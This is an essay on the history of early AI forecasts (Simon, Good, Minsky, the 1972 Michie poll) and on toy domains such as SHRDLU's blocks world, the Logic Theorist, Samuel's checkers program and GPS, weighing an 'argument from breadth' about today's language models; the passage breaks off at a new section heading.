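# The breadth of current AI compared with the toy-domain successes of early AI

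## The early forecasts and the argument from breadth

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) predicted that machines would match the human mind within a few decades. They were wrong, and people who doubt today's forecasts often cite their mistake. Defenders of today's forecasts reply with the argument from breadth. Each early program did one small thing, such as proving theorems in logic or playing draughts, whereas a single present-day system can write software, work through a chemistry problem and translate a contract. If the old forecasts failed because early programs were so narrow, their failure is poor evidence against the new ones.

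Human-level AI means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do, although the early forecasters phrased it in their own ways. A toy domain is a task setting with few objects, rules and goals, all fully specified by the programmer. Breadth is the range of fields in which one system performs well without being rebuilt for each.

### What the forecasters predicted

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to the running of organisations. Simon complained that it had so far handled only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, while most of the problems executives face are not well structured. He and his co-author Allen Newell thought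 computers would soon be able to solve those problems too. Simon and Newell (1958) wrote in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed text of the talk, that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". They added that in a "visible future" the range of problems such machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

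In his 1957 talk, Simon also made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes in full. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or qualitative statements. None of the four is a forecast of human-level AI. Simon's sentence about the range of the human mind comes close to one, but he gave no date for it. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of the period's forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body, finds Simon's meaning unclear but reads the sentence as optimistic about the next few decades. The chess prediction came true in 1997, forty years after the talk, when IBM's Deep Blue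 beat Garry Kasparov.

Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He qualified it in the next sentence by applying the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, on which machines take over the tasks where their productivity lead over people is greatest and people keep the tasks where it is smallest. He expected people to keep working in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and in face-to-face service.

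Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was talking about human-level AI. That may be a little generous, since comparative advantage can hold even when one party is better at everything. The passage therefore does not withdraw the technological claim, but it does show that Simon was not forecasting a world where people had nothing left to do. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that Simon's predictions in the 1960 essay have held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike his better-known ones about progress in AI.

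I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates more freely. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until about 1972 to 1989. The guess was conditional on someone building one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and science would advance explosively. By 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. In 1970 he wrote "c. 1994 ± 10", a central date sixteen years later than the one he had given in 1962.

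Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The 1967 forecast is probably the plainest prediction of human-level AI on a short schedule from someone building the programs, at least among forecasts of the period whose authenticity is undisputed.

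An even bolder forecast is attributed to Minsky, who denied making it. Darrach's (1970) *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and within months its powers would be "incalculable". According to Darrach, other researchers thought the timetable wishful and said they would need 15 years.

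Muehlhauser collects several good reasons to distrust the article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up", and Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project that the article describes, complained of imaginary quotations. Darrach's piece opens with an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor, finding a ramp and pushing a block off a platform, but Raphael recalled that the laboratory was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky's claim to have been a sober realist in 1970 is hard to check, since the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for it dates from 1981. The sensible course is to leave the *Life* quotation out of the record. The case that leading researchers were overoptimistic can be made without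 it, because Minsky wrote the 1967 passage himself.

### How widely others shared the optimism

The famous quotations come from very few people, but Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected one within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Michie, who ran research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, presented these estimates as samples of subjective opinion and wrote that forecasting lacked an objective basis.

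AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, notes in its summary *Michie Survey* that the paper reveals little about the poll's method. The summary also says that almost all participants expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, which does not fit the 27%. The likely cause is the coarse answer scale. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that respondents apparently had only five options, and an answer of "20 years" could be counted as either within twenty years or beyond it.

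Even so, the median is clear enough. Grace puts it at fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. She also points out that the 63 respondents outnumber the eleven other individual predictions from before 1980 in the largest collection she knew of. Those eleven are public statements, and people who make public statements about their field's future tend to be more optimistic than their colleagues.

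When Grace was writing in 2015, only the forecasts of the 27% had failed. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, so the forecasts of the 32% have now failed too, and well over half of the respondents were too early. That record is poor, but much better than the quotations suggest. But the poll came after a decade and a half of slow progress, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field in 1957 or 1967, when researchers may well have been more optimistic.

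Some individuals were sceptical in those years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of the field, said in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought on computers had met with "but qualified success". Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that he was not at all converted after they urged him to be more optimistic in a public discussion. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser, who had expected it to be weak, judged largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

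Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions. He guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, and talked mostly to optimists, he might have believed Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits the benefit of hindsight, but this suggests that a careful outsider could have found reasons to doubt the forecasts when they were made.

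The historical objection therefore rests on less evidence than its reputation implies. It still has some force, because the people who erred most were among those who knew the programs best. Conversable Economist concludes that the overoptimism of 1957 does not prove that present optimism is unfounded, but suggests that the most expert and imaginative people in a field can be so excited by its advances that they understate what remains to be done.

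### The argument in four premises

Today's defenders rest their case mostly on large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights after each round to improve similar predictions. Usually they then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems in steps and use tools such as a search engine. The user describes a task in words, and the model uses the same weights for law as for chemistry, with no separate module written for either.

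Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A mathematics benchmark, for example, might consist of several hundred problems and a program that checks the answers and reports the percentage correct. A high score is direct evidence of performance on those tasks. How well it predicts performance across the field depends on how well the tasks represent that field and on whether the model had already met them in training.

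Written out, the argument from breadth runs as follows.

1. The early forecasts rested on success in toy domains.
2. That success did not extend because the programs lacked breadth.
3. Today's leading systems have breadth.
4. Breadth removes the cause of the earlier failure, or shows that the remaining distance is short.

Conclusion: the old failures should count little against today's forecasts.

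The conclusion is weak enough that someone could accept it and still think human-level AI is a century away, for reasons unrelated to Simon or Minsky. Premise 4 also makes two claims, the second stronger than the first. The first is that breadth removes the old cause of failure, which takes away one reason for doubt but leaves room for new obstacles. The second predicts that the remaining distance is short, and it needs evidence about what is still missing.

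Premise 2 is a causal claim, so the argument fails if the cause was something other than narrowness, even if every early program was narrow. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) describes how Newell spent the years after his first programs trying to overcome the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept them from growing into a general theory of mind. This inflexibility may be the same thing as narrowness, or it may have caused the narrowness.

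Premise 3 depends on the words "one system" in the definition of breadth, because early AI was also broad if its separate programs are counted together. Simon's 1957 list of achievements ranged from logic to music, with a different program for each. In 1973, Michie named seven capacities that a primitive but complete artificial intelligence would need, including planning, recovery from error and learning from past failures. He reported that each already existed in some experimental system, and that some systems had most of them. He thought complete "working models", at the most primitive level, were "not very far off". Surveying achievements across many separate programs therefore misled at least one well-informed observer.

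### Did the forecasts rest on toy domains?

Premise 1 concerns what the forecasters had in mind, which their own texts partly settle. It fits Simon and Newell best. They introduced their four predictions with the words "on the basis of these developments", referring to a program that discovered proofs in logic, one that learned to tell a letter A from a letter O, one that played fair checkers, and several that played rudimentary chess. A recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page traces the chess forecast to the chess program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had described in print. Its writer, who misdates the talk by a year, had read the articles and laughed because he "knew too much about chess".

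One program on Simon's list designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specification to the finished design. The work was narrow, but the designs had to satisfy customers and the laws of physics, so it is hard to call the program a toy. Simon also warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". He relied as well on the speed at which research was moving and on the belief that he and Newell now had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve problems without a fixed procedure. His argument depended heavily on the theory, because if the same few principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, a handful of small programs is enough to show that someone has found them. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, reported the same faith among the young researchers of the day, who believed that whoever understood the essence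 of great chess would have understood the core of human intellect.

Minsky's 1967 forecast follows a similar pattern. He listed what he saw as "the beginnings": machines that played games or learned to, machines that handled abstract mathematics, and machines that dealt with ordinary-language expressions. In the 1961 discussion with Pierce, he had instead appealed to a trend, saying that one IBM computer was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years before.

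The blocks world, a simulated or real table of blocks that a program rearranges, came too late to influence most of these forecasts. Terry Winograd's program for conversing about blocks, the most famous of the kind, dates from a 1970 thesis, so it cannot have inspired the forecasts of 1957 to 1967, although popular accounts often link them. The forecast in *Life* did appear alongside a block-pushing robot, but it was Darrach who brought in the robot, and he may also have been the source of the forecast.

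Good's 1962 estimate does not fit premise 1 at all, because it started from biology and cost. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". A machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. His reasoning did not rely on success at board games, and his choice of example suggests that he thought such success irrelevant. The survey respondents left no record of their reasons.

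Premise 1 is therefore true of Simon, Newell and Minsky, except that their programs persuaded them only because they also believed in universal principles of thought. This exception helps the argument from breadth somewhat, because Simon had to assume that what worked in logic would work elsewhere, whereas anyone with access to a language model can test it in other domains. But Good's predicted dates were also wrong, and the narrowness of the early programs does not explain why. Muehlhauser reports only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power towards an estimate of the human brain's computing power, rather than relying on successes in toy domains. Forecasters who extrapolate from computing power today use the same method, and the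 breadth of current systems does not resolve doubts about it.

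## What made blocks, board games and logic proofs toy domains

Premise 1 is informative only if someone can tell whether a task is a toy by inspecting it, without first checking how well programs do on it. People often call a problem a toy as soon as a computer has solved it. By that definition, every early success was on a toy, and the premise is trivially true. Four conditions make it possible to classify a task by inspection.

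1. Closed objects: before the program runs, someone can list every kind of thing that may turn up and every property it may have.
2. Complete rules: in every situation, the rules settle which actions are allowed and what each action changes.
3. Testable goal: a short calculation shows whether the program has succeeded, and no person has to judge the result.
4. Prepared representation: the program starts from symbols that the programmer chose, and the programmer has already left out whatever does not matter.

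A toy domain also has few objects, rules and goals, though no sharp line separates few from many.

The easiest condition to overlook is that these programs were given a prepared representation. Someone looking at a real table of blocks has to pick out the blocks from among shadows, scratches and perhaps a sleeve. When a program is given the statement "B1 is a red block", a person has already done that work for it.

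Researchers at the time used the word "toy" themselves. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, written for the US defence agency that funded their laboratory, Minsky and Papert (1970) described toy problems as puzzles, games and other situations with little or no connection to the rest of reality, though some of these situations may be quite practical. They wrote that AI techniques were generally advanced by human standards on such problems, but that the programs of the day could "hardly approach the competence of a small child" when a task called for some understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires. The four conditions describe what separates a task from the rest of reality in this way.

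### One command in SHRDLU

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. The user typed English sentences on a teletype, and a screen showed a simulated table with blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot hand. The program carried out orders, answered questions and accepted some new facts. Winograd wrote in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that it occupied about 100K of storage on a PDP-10 computer and took ten to fifteen seconds on average to respond.

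SHRDLU has a parser that works out grammatical structure, routines that handle meaning, a deductive system that also plans actions, and simpler routines that compose replies. All of them draw on a list of facts about the table. Its entries record, for example, that B1 is a block, that B1 is red, and that B1 supports B2. The picture on the screen is for the user, and the program reasons only from the list.

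One order in the published dialogue, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", has two readings. Either the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it.

The parser reads from left to right. It finds "put" first and, because the dictionary lists "put" as the basic form of a verb, treats the sentence as a command. It then looks for a noun group, a phrase describing an object. Ben-Avi's course notes, *Shrdlu*, list the slots of a noun group in order: a word such as "the", an ordinal, a number, adjectives, nouns used as adjectives, the main noun, and qualifying phrases. Most slots can stay empty. The words "the blue pyramid on the block" fit these slots, with "on the block" as a qualifying phrase, so the parser proposes them as a unit.

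Before the parser goes further, a meaning routine checks the proposed phrase "the blue pyramid on the block". The dictionary marks a pyramid as a physical object that the hand can move, so the phrase passes that check. But "the" refers to one particular object, so the routine has the deductive system search the fact list for a blue pyramid resting on the block. It finds none, because the pyramid and a blue block are both in the box but the pyramid is not on the block. The parser therefore backs up and keeps only "the blue pyramid". It then treats "on the block in the box" as a place, and another search confirms that the box contains exactly one block. As Ben-Avi points out, earlier parsers could at best return every possible reading of an ambiguous sentence, because they could not check which one fitted the situation.

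The program then converts the sentence into instructions in Micro-Planner, a programming language for stating goals and ways of reaching them. Each action has its own procedure, which can call others. The procedure for grasping an object first checks that the hand can move the object, and then whether the hand already holds it. If the hand holds something else, the procedure calls another to get rid of it. That one calls a procedure to find an empty place on the table, which calls another to work out where the hand must go, and a final procedure moves the hand. To clear the top of a block, a procedure removes whatever the block supports, then checks again until nothing remains. Once the pyramid is in place, the program prints "OK".

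The most lifelike part of the dialogue also comes from this chain of goals. The user asks why the program picked up a small object, then asks why again about each answer. The program answers that it was to get rid of the object, then to clear a red cube, then to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to". For each answer, it looks up the goal one level higher in its stored record and puts it into English.

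A forum post, *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, suggests how such exchanges with SHRDLU could have misled experts. Because they knew how little machinery lay behind the replies, they could have concluded that understanding was simpler than anyone had supposed, rather than that the program was a deep thinker. This is a conjecture about what they thought, but it agrees with the faith in a few universal principles that Simon and his younger colleagues expressed. Winograd himself was more guarded by 1974, when he told an audience in Tokyo, in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974), that he would now do many things in the program very differently.

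### Where SHRDLU failed

SHRDLU meets all four conditions, with one small exception. Its fact list gives every object's colour, shape, size and location from the start but leaves ownership for the user to fill in, for instance by claiming every block that is not red and disclaiming anything that supports a pyramid. If the user then asks whether they own the box, the program correctly answers no, because the box has a pyramid in it. It accepts claims about ownership without checking them, but it does check claims about location. When told that five blocks were to the left of the box at a certain moment, it replies that there were only four and lists them.

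Users can add words to Winograd's program. It stops at the unknown word "steeple", accepts a definition of it as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and builds one on request. But the definition only combines words that were already in the dictionary, so users cannot introduce anything that Winograd's original categories do not cover.

The program cannot answer some simple questions even about its own blocks world. Asked whether a pyramid can be supported by a block, it answers yes because it finds an example on the table. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answers "I don't know" because the scene contains no example and the program cannot inspect the procedures that determine what it can stack. When the user then orders it to stack two pyramids, it tries, fails and reports that it cannot. Its procedures contain the relevant knowledge, but the program can use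 that knowledge only by attempting to stack.

Winograd illustrated a deeper limit with the everyday sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." Grammar and word meanings slightly favour the bottle as the thing that broke. But if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" must be the table, because nobody would use tools to mend a bottle. If the speaker has asked for the furniture polish, "it" must be the bottle, because people polish a table after a spill, not after it has collapsed. To work out what "it" means, the listener needs to know about tools, spills and furniture, and must also assume that the speaker mentioned the accident to explain the request.

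This was a thought experiment, since SHRDLU would have stopped at the first word missing from its dictionary. Adding the words would not have been enough. The program had a very primitive model of the speaker, which ruled out any reading of a question that the user's earlier sentences had already answered. Winograd thought that rules of this kind covered only the tiniest part of the relevant knowledge. He also noted that the program did not handle hypothetical statements and accepted only a limited range of new information.

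Ben-Avi points out that SHRDLU also depends on the closed world because its reasoning does not distinguish between a false statement and one whose truth is unknown. When the user asks whether there are any steeples, the program searches for one, finds none and answers that there are none. This is correct on the simulated table because the program's list of facts is complete. Someone who reasoned this way about the real world would conclude that a colleague has no sister because nobody has mentioned one.

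The demonstration was also less robust than the published dialogue suggests. About twenty years later, in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled working through the dialogue carefully, line by line. He said the program would probably have answered a question close in form and content to one in the dialogue, but he never tried to make it good enough for a stranger to use. The pressure was to have something to demonstrate, and he thought AI had suffered a lot from this. He compared the results to Potemkin villages, which look good from the front but have too little behind them.

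Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, recalls on the web page *SHRDLU resurrection* that Winograd, rushing to finish before his thesis defence, patched the running program directly and never copied the changes back into the source code. The group kept using that one copy until changes to the machine's operating system gradually broke it.

These recollections do not show that SHRDLU was faked. Winograd wrote that the dialogue used no specially included sentence patterns, and the grammar covered a large part of English. But the program seems to have been untested on most of the sentences within its scope. The demonstration therefore fell short of ordinary conversation in two ways. The published dialogue covered only some of what a person might say about blocks, and it did not extend to the rest of the world. Accounts of the period usually discuss only the second limitation, although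 the first is enough to show that SHRDLU had not mastered even its own toy domain.

### Why researchers built micro-worlds on purpose

The blocks were a deliberate choice, made for good reasons. During the 1950s and early 1960s, most work on computers and language went into machine translation, which aimed at wide coverage. The original plan, as Winograd describes it, was to look up each word in a dictionary and then rearrange the words to suit the grammar of the other language. This runs into trouble with pairs such as "the fish was bought by the cook" and "the fish was bought by the river". The sentences have the same form but need different constructions in Japanese, and the translator can choose between them only by knowing that rivers do not buy things. A National Academy of Sciences report, which Winograd dates to 1964, concluded that the existing techniques would not succeed.

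If understanding a sentence takes knowledge of the world, researchers cannot study language apart from everything else a person knows. They also cannot give a program all of that knowledge, and Winograd considered trying to do so "clearly folly at this point". He instead picked a tiny bit of the world and gave the program deep knowledge of it, so that grammar, meaning, memory and planning could all work together. Researchers who use a micro-world therefore give up breadth of subject to study how different abilities combine. Most rival projects studied one component, such as grammar, on its own.

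Minsky and Papert centred their research plan on combining many kinds of knowledge in one system. They thought this raised the most important problems in the field, and that working on them was the most direct path to "generality", by which they meant systems that don't need rebuilding whenever their problems change slightly. They described a micro-world as a fairyland where things are so simple that nearly every statement about them would be false of the real world. They still wanted a whole collection of micro-worlds, and hoped to learn how to use them without being misled by what was false in them.

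Physicists similarly begin with a frictionless plane. This works in physics because they can account for friction later by adding a term to the equation and keeping the rest. Whether knowledge could be built up the same way was an open question in 1970. Perhaps researchers could extend a model of blocks to furniture, then to shops, and keep going. Or perhaps each new subject changes how the program must interpret the old ones, as the furniture polish changes what "it" means in the sentence about the bottle.

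The proposal contains some evidence of progress. Minsky and Papert report that Patrick Winston's new program for learning descriptions could solve some problems from an earlier thesis without much modification, and that Winograd's language system also worked very well on problems of mechanical manipulation. They also report that their existing vision systems worked well only on very simple objects, in light that cast few shadows and reflections. The leaders of the laboratory that did most to promote micro-worlds therefore knew that their results came from simplified settings, but they could not know how much of the work would carry over.

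### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had the Logic Theorist running in 1956, early enough to influence the forecasts of 1957. The program tried to prove theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. That chapter deals with propositional logic, in which letters represent statements and words such as "or", "not" and "implies" join them.

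This domain fully meets the four conditions. Its objects are formulas. The program begins with five axioms and has three rules for making new formulas. It may substitute any formula for a letter throughout, replace a connective by its definition, or conclude "B" from "A" and "A implies B". It succeeds when the last line of a proof matches the target formula.

Newell, Shaw and Simon made the program work backward from the target formula. Working forward, by applying the rules to the axioms and then to the results, produces endless true formulas, almost all unrelated to the target. The program first checks whether a substitution turns some axiom or earlier theorem into the target. If none does, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies the target" and tries to prove A, which would complete the proof. It can also chain implications. If the target is "a implies c" and the program already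 has "a implies b", it tries to prove "b implies c".

The proof of "p implies p" shows how a chain works. An earlier theorem states that p implies "p or p". If the program takes this as the first link, it only has to show that "p or p" implies p, which is an axiom. The search ends there, and the steps in reverse order form the proof. Harder theorems produce many possible subproblems, and the program applies the same methods to each until it solves one or runs out of time or memory.

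In a 1957 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that the program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. They presented the theorems in the book's order, and the program could use all earlier theorems in each proof, including those it had failed to prove. This helped considerably because Whitehead and Russell had arranged the theorems so that each would be useful for later ones. About half of the successful proofs took less than a minute. For theorem 2.85, the program found a more elegant proof than the one in the book.

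That result impressed people because most of them find proving theorems hard. The logician Hao Wang soon showed how much easier it could be for a machine. In 1958 he wrote a program for an IBM computer that proved all of the more than 200 propositional theorems in *Principia* in a few minutes of computing. This was possible because a machine can test whether a propositional formula is always true by checking every combination of true and false for its letters. Wang used a more efficient procedure of the same general kind.

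Newell and Simon could fairly answer that they wanted to study how people search when they have no procedure guaranteed to find a proof, and that Wang's program did not address this question. But the comparison makes the Logic Theorist's score weaker evidence that its methods were powerful, because Wang's program did better on the same material without anything like human insight.

### Samuel's checkers program

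Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, chose checkers because its rules are simple but playing well is difficult. His 1959 paper describes a program that looks ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and adjusts its scoring by playing against itself.

Lookahead means generating each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on. Samuel's program usually looked three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further when captures were pending. It then scored the final positions and worked back, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 and −2 to the machine, and another allows replies worth +1 and 0. The program values the first move at −2 and the second at 0, so it plays the second, even though the first could lead to +3.

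The scores come from a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures one feature of the position, such as control of the centre or freedom to move, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. The difference in pieces had a separate weight that the program could not change. Without a fixed standard like this, the program might have learned to score positions consistently and still play badly.

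The program learned by playing against a copy of itself. One copy, which Samuel called Alpha, compared its formula's score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead. The second score is usually more accurate because it accounts for later moves, so Alpha adjusted its weights to bring the formula's score closer to it. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during a game and took over Alpha's weights when Alpha won. If Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of weights. The program also replaced features that predicted little with others from Samuel's list.

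A separate version learned by rote. It stored positions with the scores that lookahead had given them. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could use the stored score instead of repeating the earlier search.

Samuel reported that a program could learn in eight to ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. The result was important because it refuted the common claim that a computer can do only what its programmer already knows how to do. But Samuel supplied both the representation of the board and every feature used to evaluate it. The learning procedure only selected and weighted those features, so the result did not show that the machine had found its own way of describing the game.

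The match record of Samuel's checkers program is much weaker than its reputation. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, and the press covered the win heavily. Nealey won a six-game rematch the following year with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, then rivals for the world championship, and lost all eight. The draws with Nealey suggest that the program was competent, but the eight losses show a wide gap between it and a champion, which a single win could not measure. None of these games tested whether Samuel's methods would work on anything other than checkers.

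### Small, closed and easy

All three programs worked in domains that meet the four conditions, but the domains differ greatly in difficulty. The word "toy" obscures this difference because it suggests that a task is closed, small and easy. A task is closed if it meets the four conditions, small if it has few objects and few possible arrangements, and easy if a known method solves it with modest effort. Harder examples show that a task can have some of these properties without the others.

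| Task | Closed? | Small? | Easy for a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks on SHRDLU's table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propositional theorems in *Principia* | Yes | Yes, in the examples tried | Yes, with a suitable procedure |
| Checkers | Yes | Few rules, very many positions | No |
| Chess | Yes | Few rules, vastly more positions | No |
| Proofs in formal mathematics | Yes | Few rules, unlimited theorems | No |
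| Working out what "it" means in conversation | No | No | Not for any program of the period |

Chess and checkers are toy domains on the definition used here because they have closed rules and few kinds of object. Both are still hard, which is why chess is the usual objection to calling games toys. The rules of chess fit on a page and cover every position, but machines took decades to master it. Checkers is simpler, but it has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did not prove until 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Critics of the early game programs are therefore wrong to call games trivial, but they can fairly point out that a chess player never has to discover a new kind of piece or decide whether the goal is still checkmate.

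A program can easily reach any arrangement of blocks if it may first put every block on the table and then build upward. Finding the shortest sequence of moves is harder. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids an explosive growth in computation in the worst cases as the number of blocks increases. The world is equally closed in both versions, so the added difficulty comes only from requiring the shortest plan.

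Logic is a harder case for the definition. Whitehead and Russell's language can express far more than the simple theorems in their second chapter. With suitable axioms, mathematicians can write nearly all of mathematics in a formal language with few symbols and rules, and a machine can check each proof. Proof in formal mathematics therefore meets all four conditions, but it is hardly a toy domain. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can determine the validity of every formula in the richer logic that formal mathematics requires.

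Formal mathematics only partly meets the "few" in the definition of a toy domain, because it has few symbols and rules but unlimited possible goals. As a whole, it is therefore closed but not a toy. A fixed list of 52 elementary theorems, with all the earlier ones supplied, is both closed and a toy. Mathematicians also do much of their work outside the formal system, such as choosing definitions, deciding which conjectures deserve attention, and translating informal ideas into symbols.

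Some early systems were useful to geologists and chemists but were still closed, as the toy domains were. William Woods built LUNAR between 1967 and 1972 to answer geologists' questions about the rock samples that astronauts brought back from the Moon. Winograd's example is a request for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks. The answers were useful, but the database held only a few kinds of fact about each rock, which people had entered in advance in a special format. Minsky and Papert likewise credited DENDRAL, a Stanford chemistry program, with real competence on hard technical problems, provided that the necessary knowledge could be put in "reasonably restricted forms".

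By contrast, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, would reply to a sentence on any subject, but "at the expense of not really trying to understand it", as Winograd puts it. The program imitated a psychiatrist. Winograd explains that when a sentence contained "mother", ELIZA asked the user to say more about the family, and that it turned any sentence beginning "I am" into a question about how long this had been so. If someone typed "I am therefore I think", it would ask how long they had been therefore they think.

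ELIZA matters to the argument from breadth because it was an early program with no restriction on subject, and people could be quite convinced that it understood them. It still lacked breadth, which means performing well in many fields, because it performed well in none. The fact that a system answers questions on every subject is therefore no evidence of breadth until someone has checked the answers. Checking is easiest in closed domains, where the goal is testable, and hardest in open ones such as the conversation about the broken bottle.

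## Why the early successes did not extend

Premise 2 of the argument from breadth holds that the early successes did not extend because the programs were too narrow. But some of the same researchers had set out to write a general program, and they thought they had made a good start. At the end of 1958, a year after Simon's forecasts, Newell and Simon (1958) completed *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. The program, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw and named the General Problem Solver (GPS), kept its method of reasoning separate from its information about any particular problem, so the same code could work on logic exercises and river-crossing puzzles. If narrowness explains the failure, GPS must have been narrow in the same way as the other programs.

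### Means-ends analysis on a small puzzle

GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action was not yet possible, the program turned the missing conditions into new goals and handled each the same way.

In one puzzle that researchers encoded for GPS, a monkey stands by the door of a room. A box stands by the window, and bananas hang from the middle of the ceiling, out of reach. The monkey can walk anywhere. If it is beside the box, it can push the box or climb onto it. It can grab the bananas if it is on the box and the box is under them.

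1. The monkey should have the bananas and does not. The table lists grabbing as the action for this difference, but the box is in the wrong place and the monkey is on the floor.
2. The program makes the position of the box its next goal. The table lists pushing, but the monkey is not beside the box.
3. The program makes the position of the monkey its next goal. The table lists walking, which is possible at once, so the monkey walks to the window.
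4. The monkey can now push the box under the bananas, climb up and grab them.

In step 2, the program could have dealt first with the monkey being on the floor. The monkey would then have climbed the box by the window and had to get down again to push it. GPS avoids this detour if someone has ranked the differences by difficulty, because it then works on the hardest one first.

The same method works for logic. The objects become formulas, the actions become rules of inference, and a difference might be a letter that occurs in one formula but not in the other. But before GPS could start on either problem, a person had to describe the objects, the actions and their conditions, the goal, the kinds of difference, and the table that connects differences with actions. That person also chose to include the box and leave out the curtains. GPS could not have used a broom in the corner until someone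 added it to the list of objects and wrote an action for knocking things down.

An early version of GPS came with descriptions of two problem domains, logic and a river-crossing puzzle, and an account of how a programmer might add more. By 1967, how to encode a problem had become a research topic of its own, and *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) was devoted to it.

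GPS also had trouble as a theory of human thought, which was its main purpose. Newell and Simon compared its steps on a logic exercise with the remarks of a person thinking aloud while solving the same exercise. In 1961 they called the program a rather good first approximation to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. Dreyfus (1965), in the RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out where the two records differed. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to this. They suggested giving the program a little hindsight. Dreyfus answered that a program that rechecked all its past steps would get hopelessly bogged down, so it would need a way to choose which step to check. In 1962 Newell wrote that most of the problems of organising such programs were "unsolved to some extent".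 According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, he later tried to overcome the inflexibility of GPS and other programs.

### Three kinds of generality

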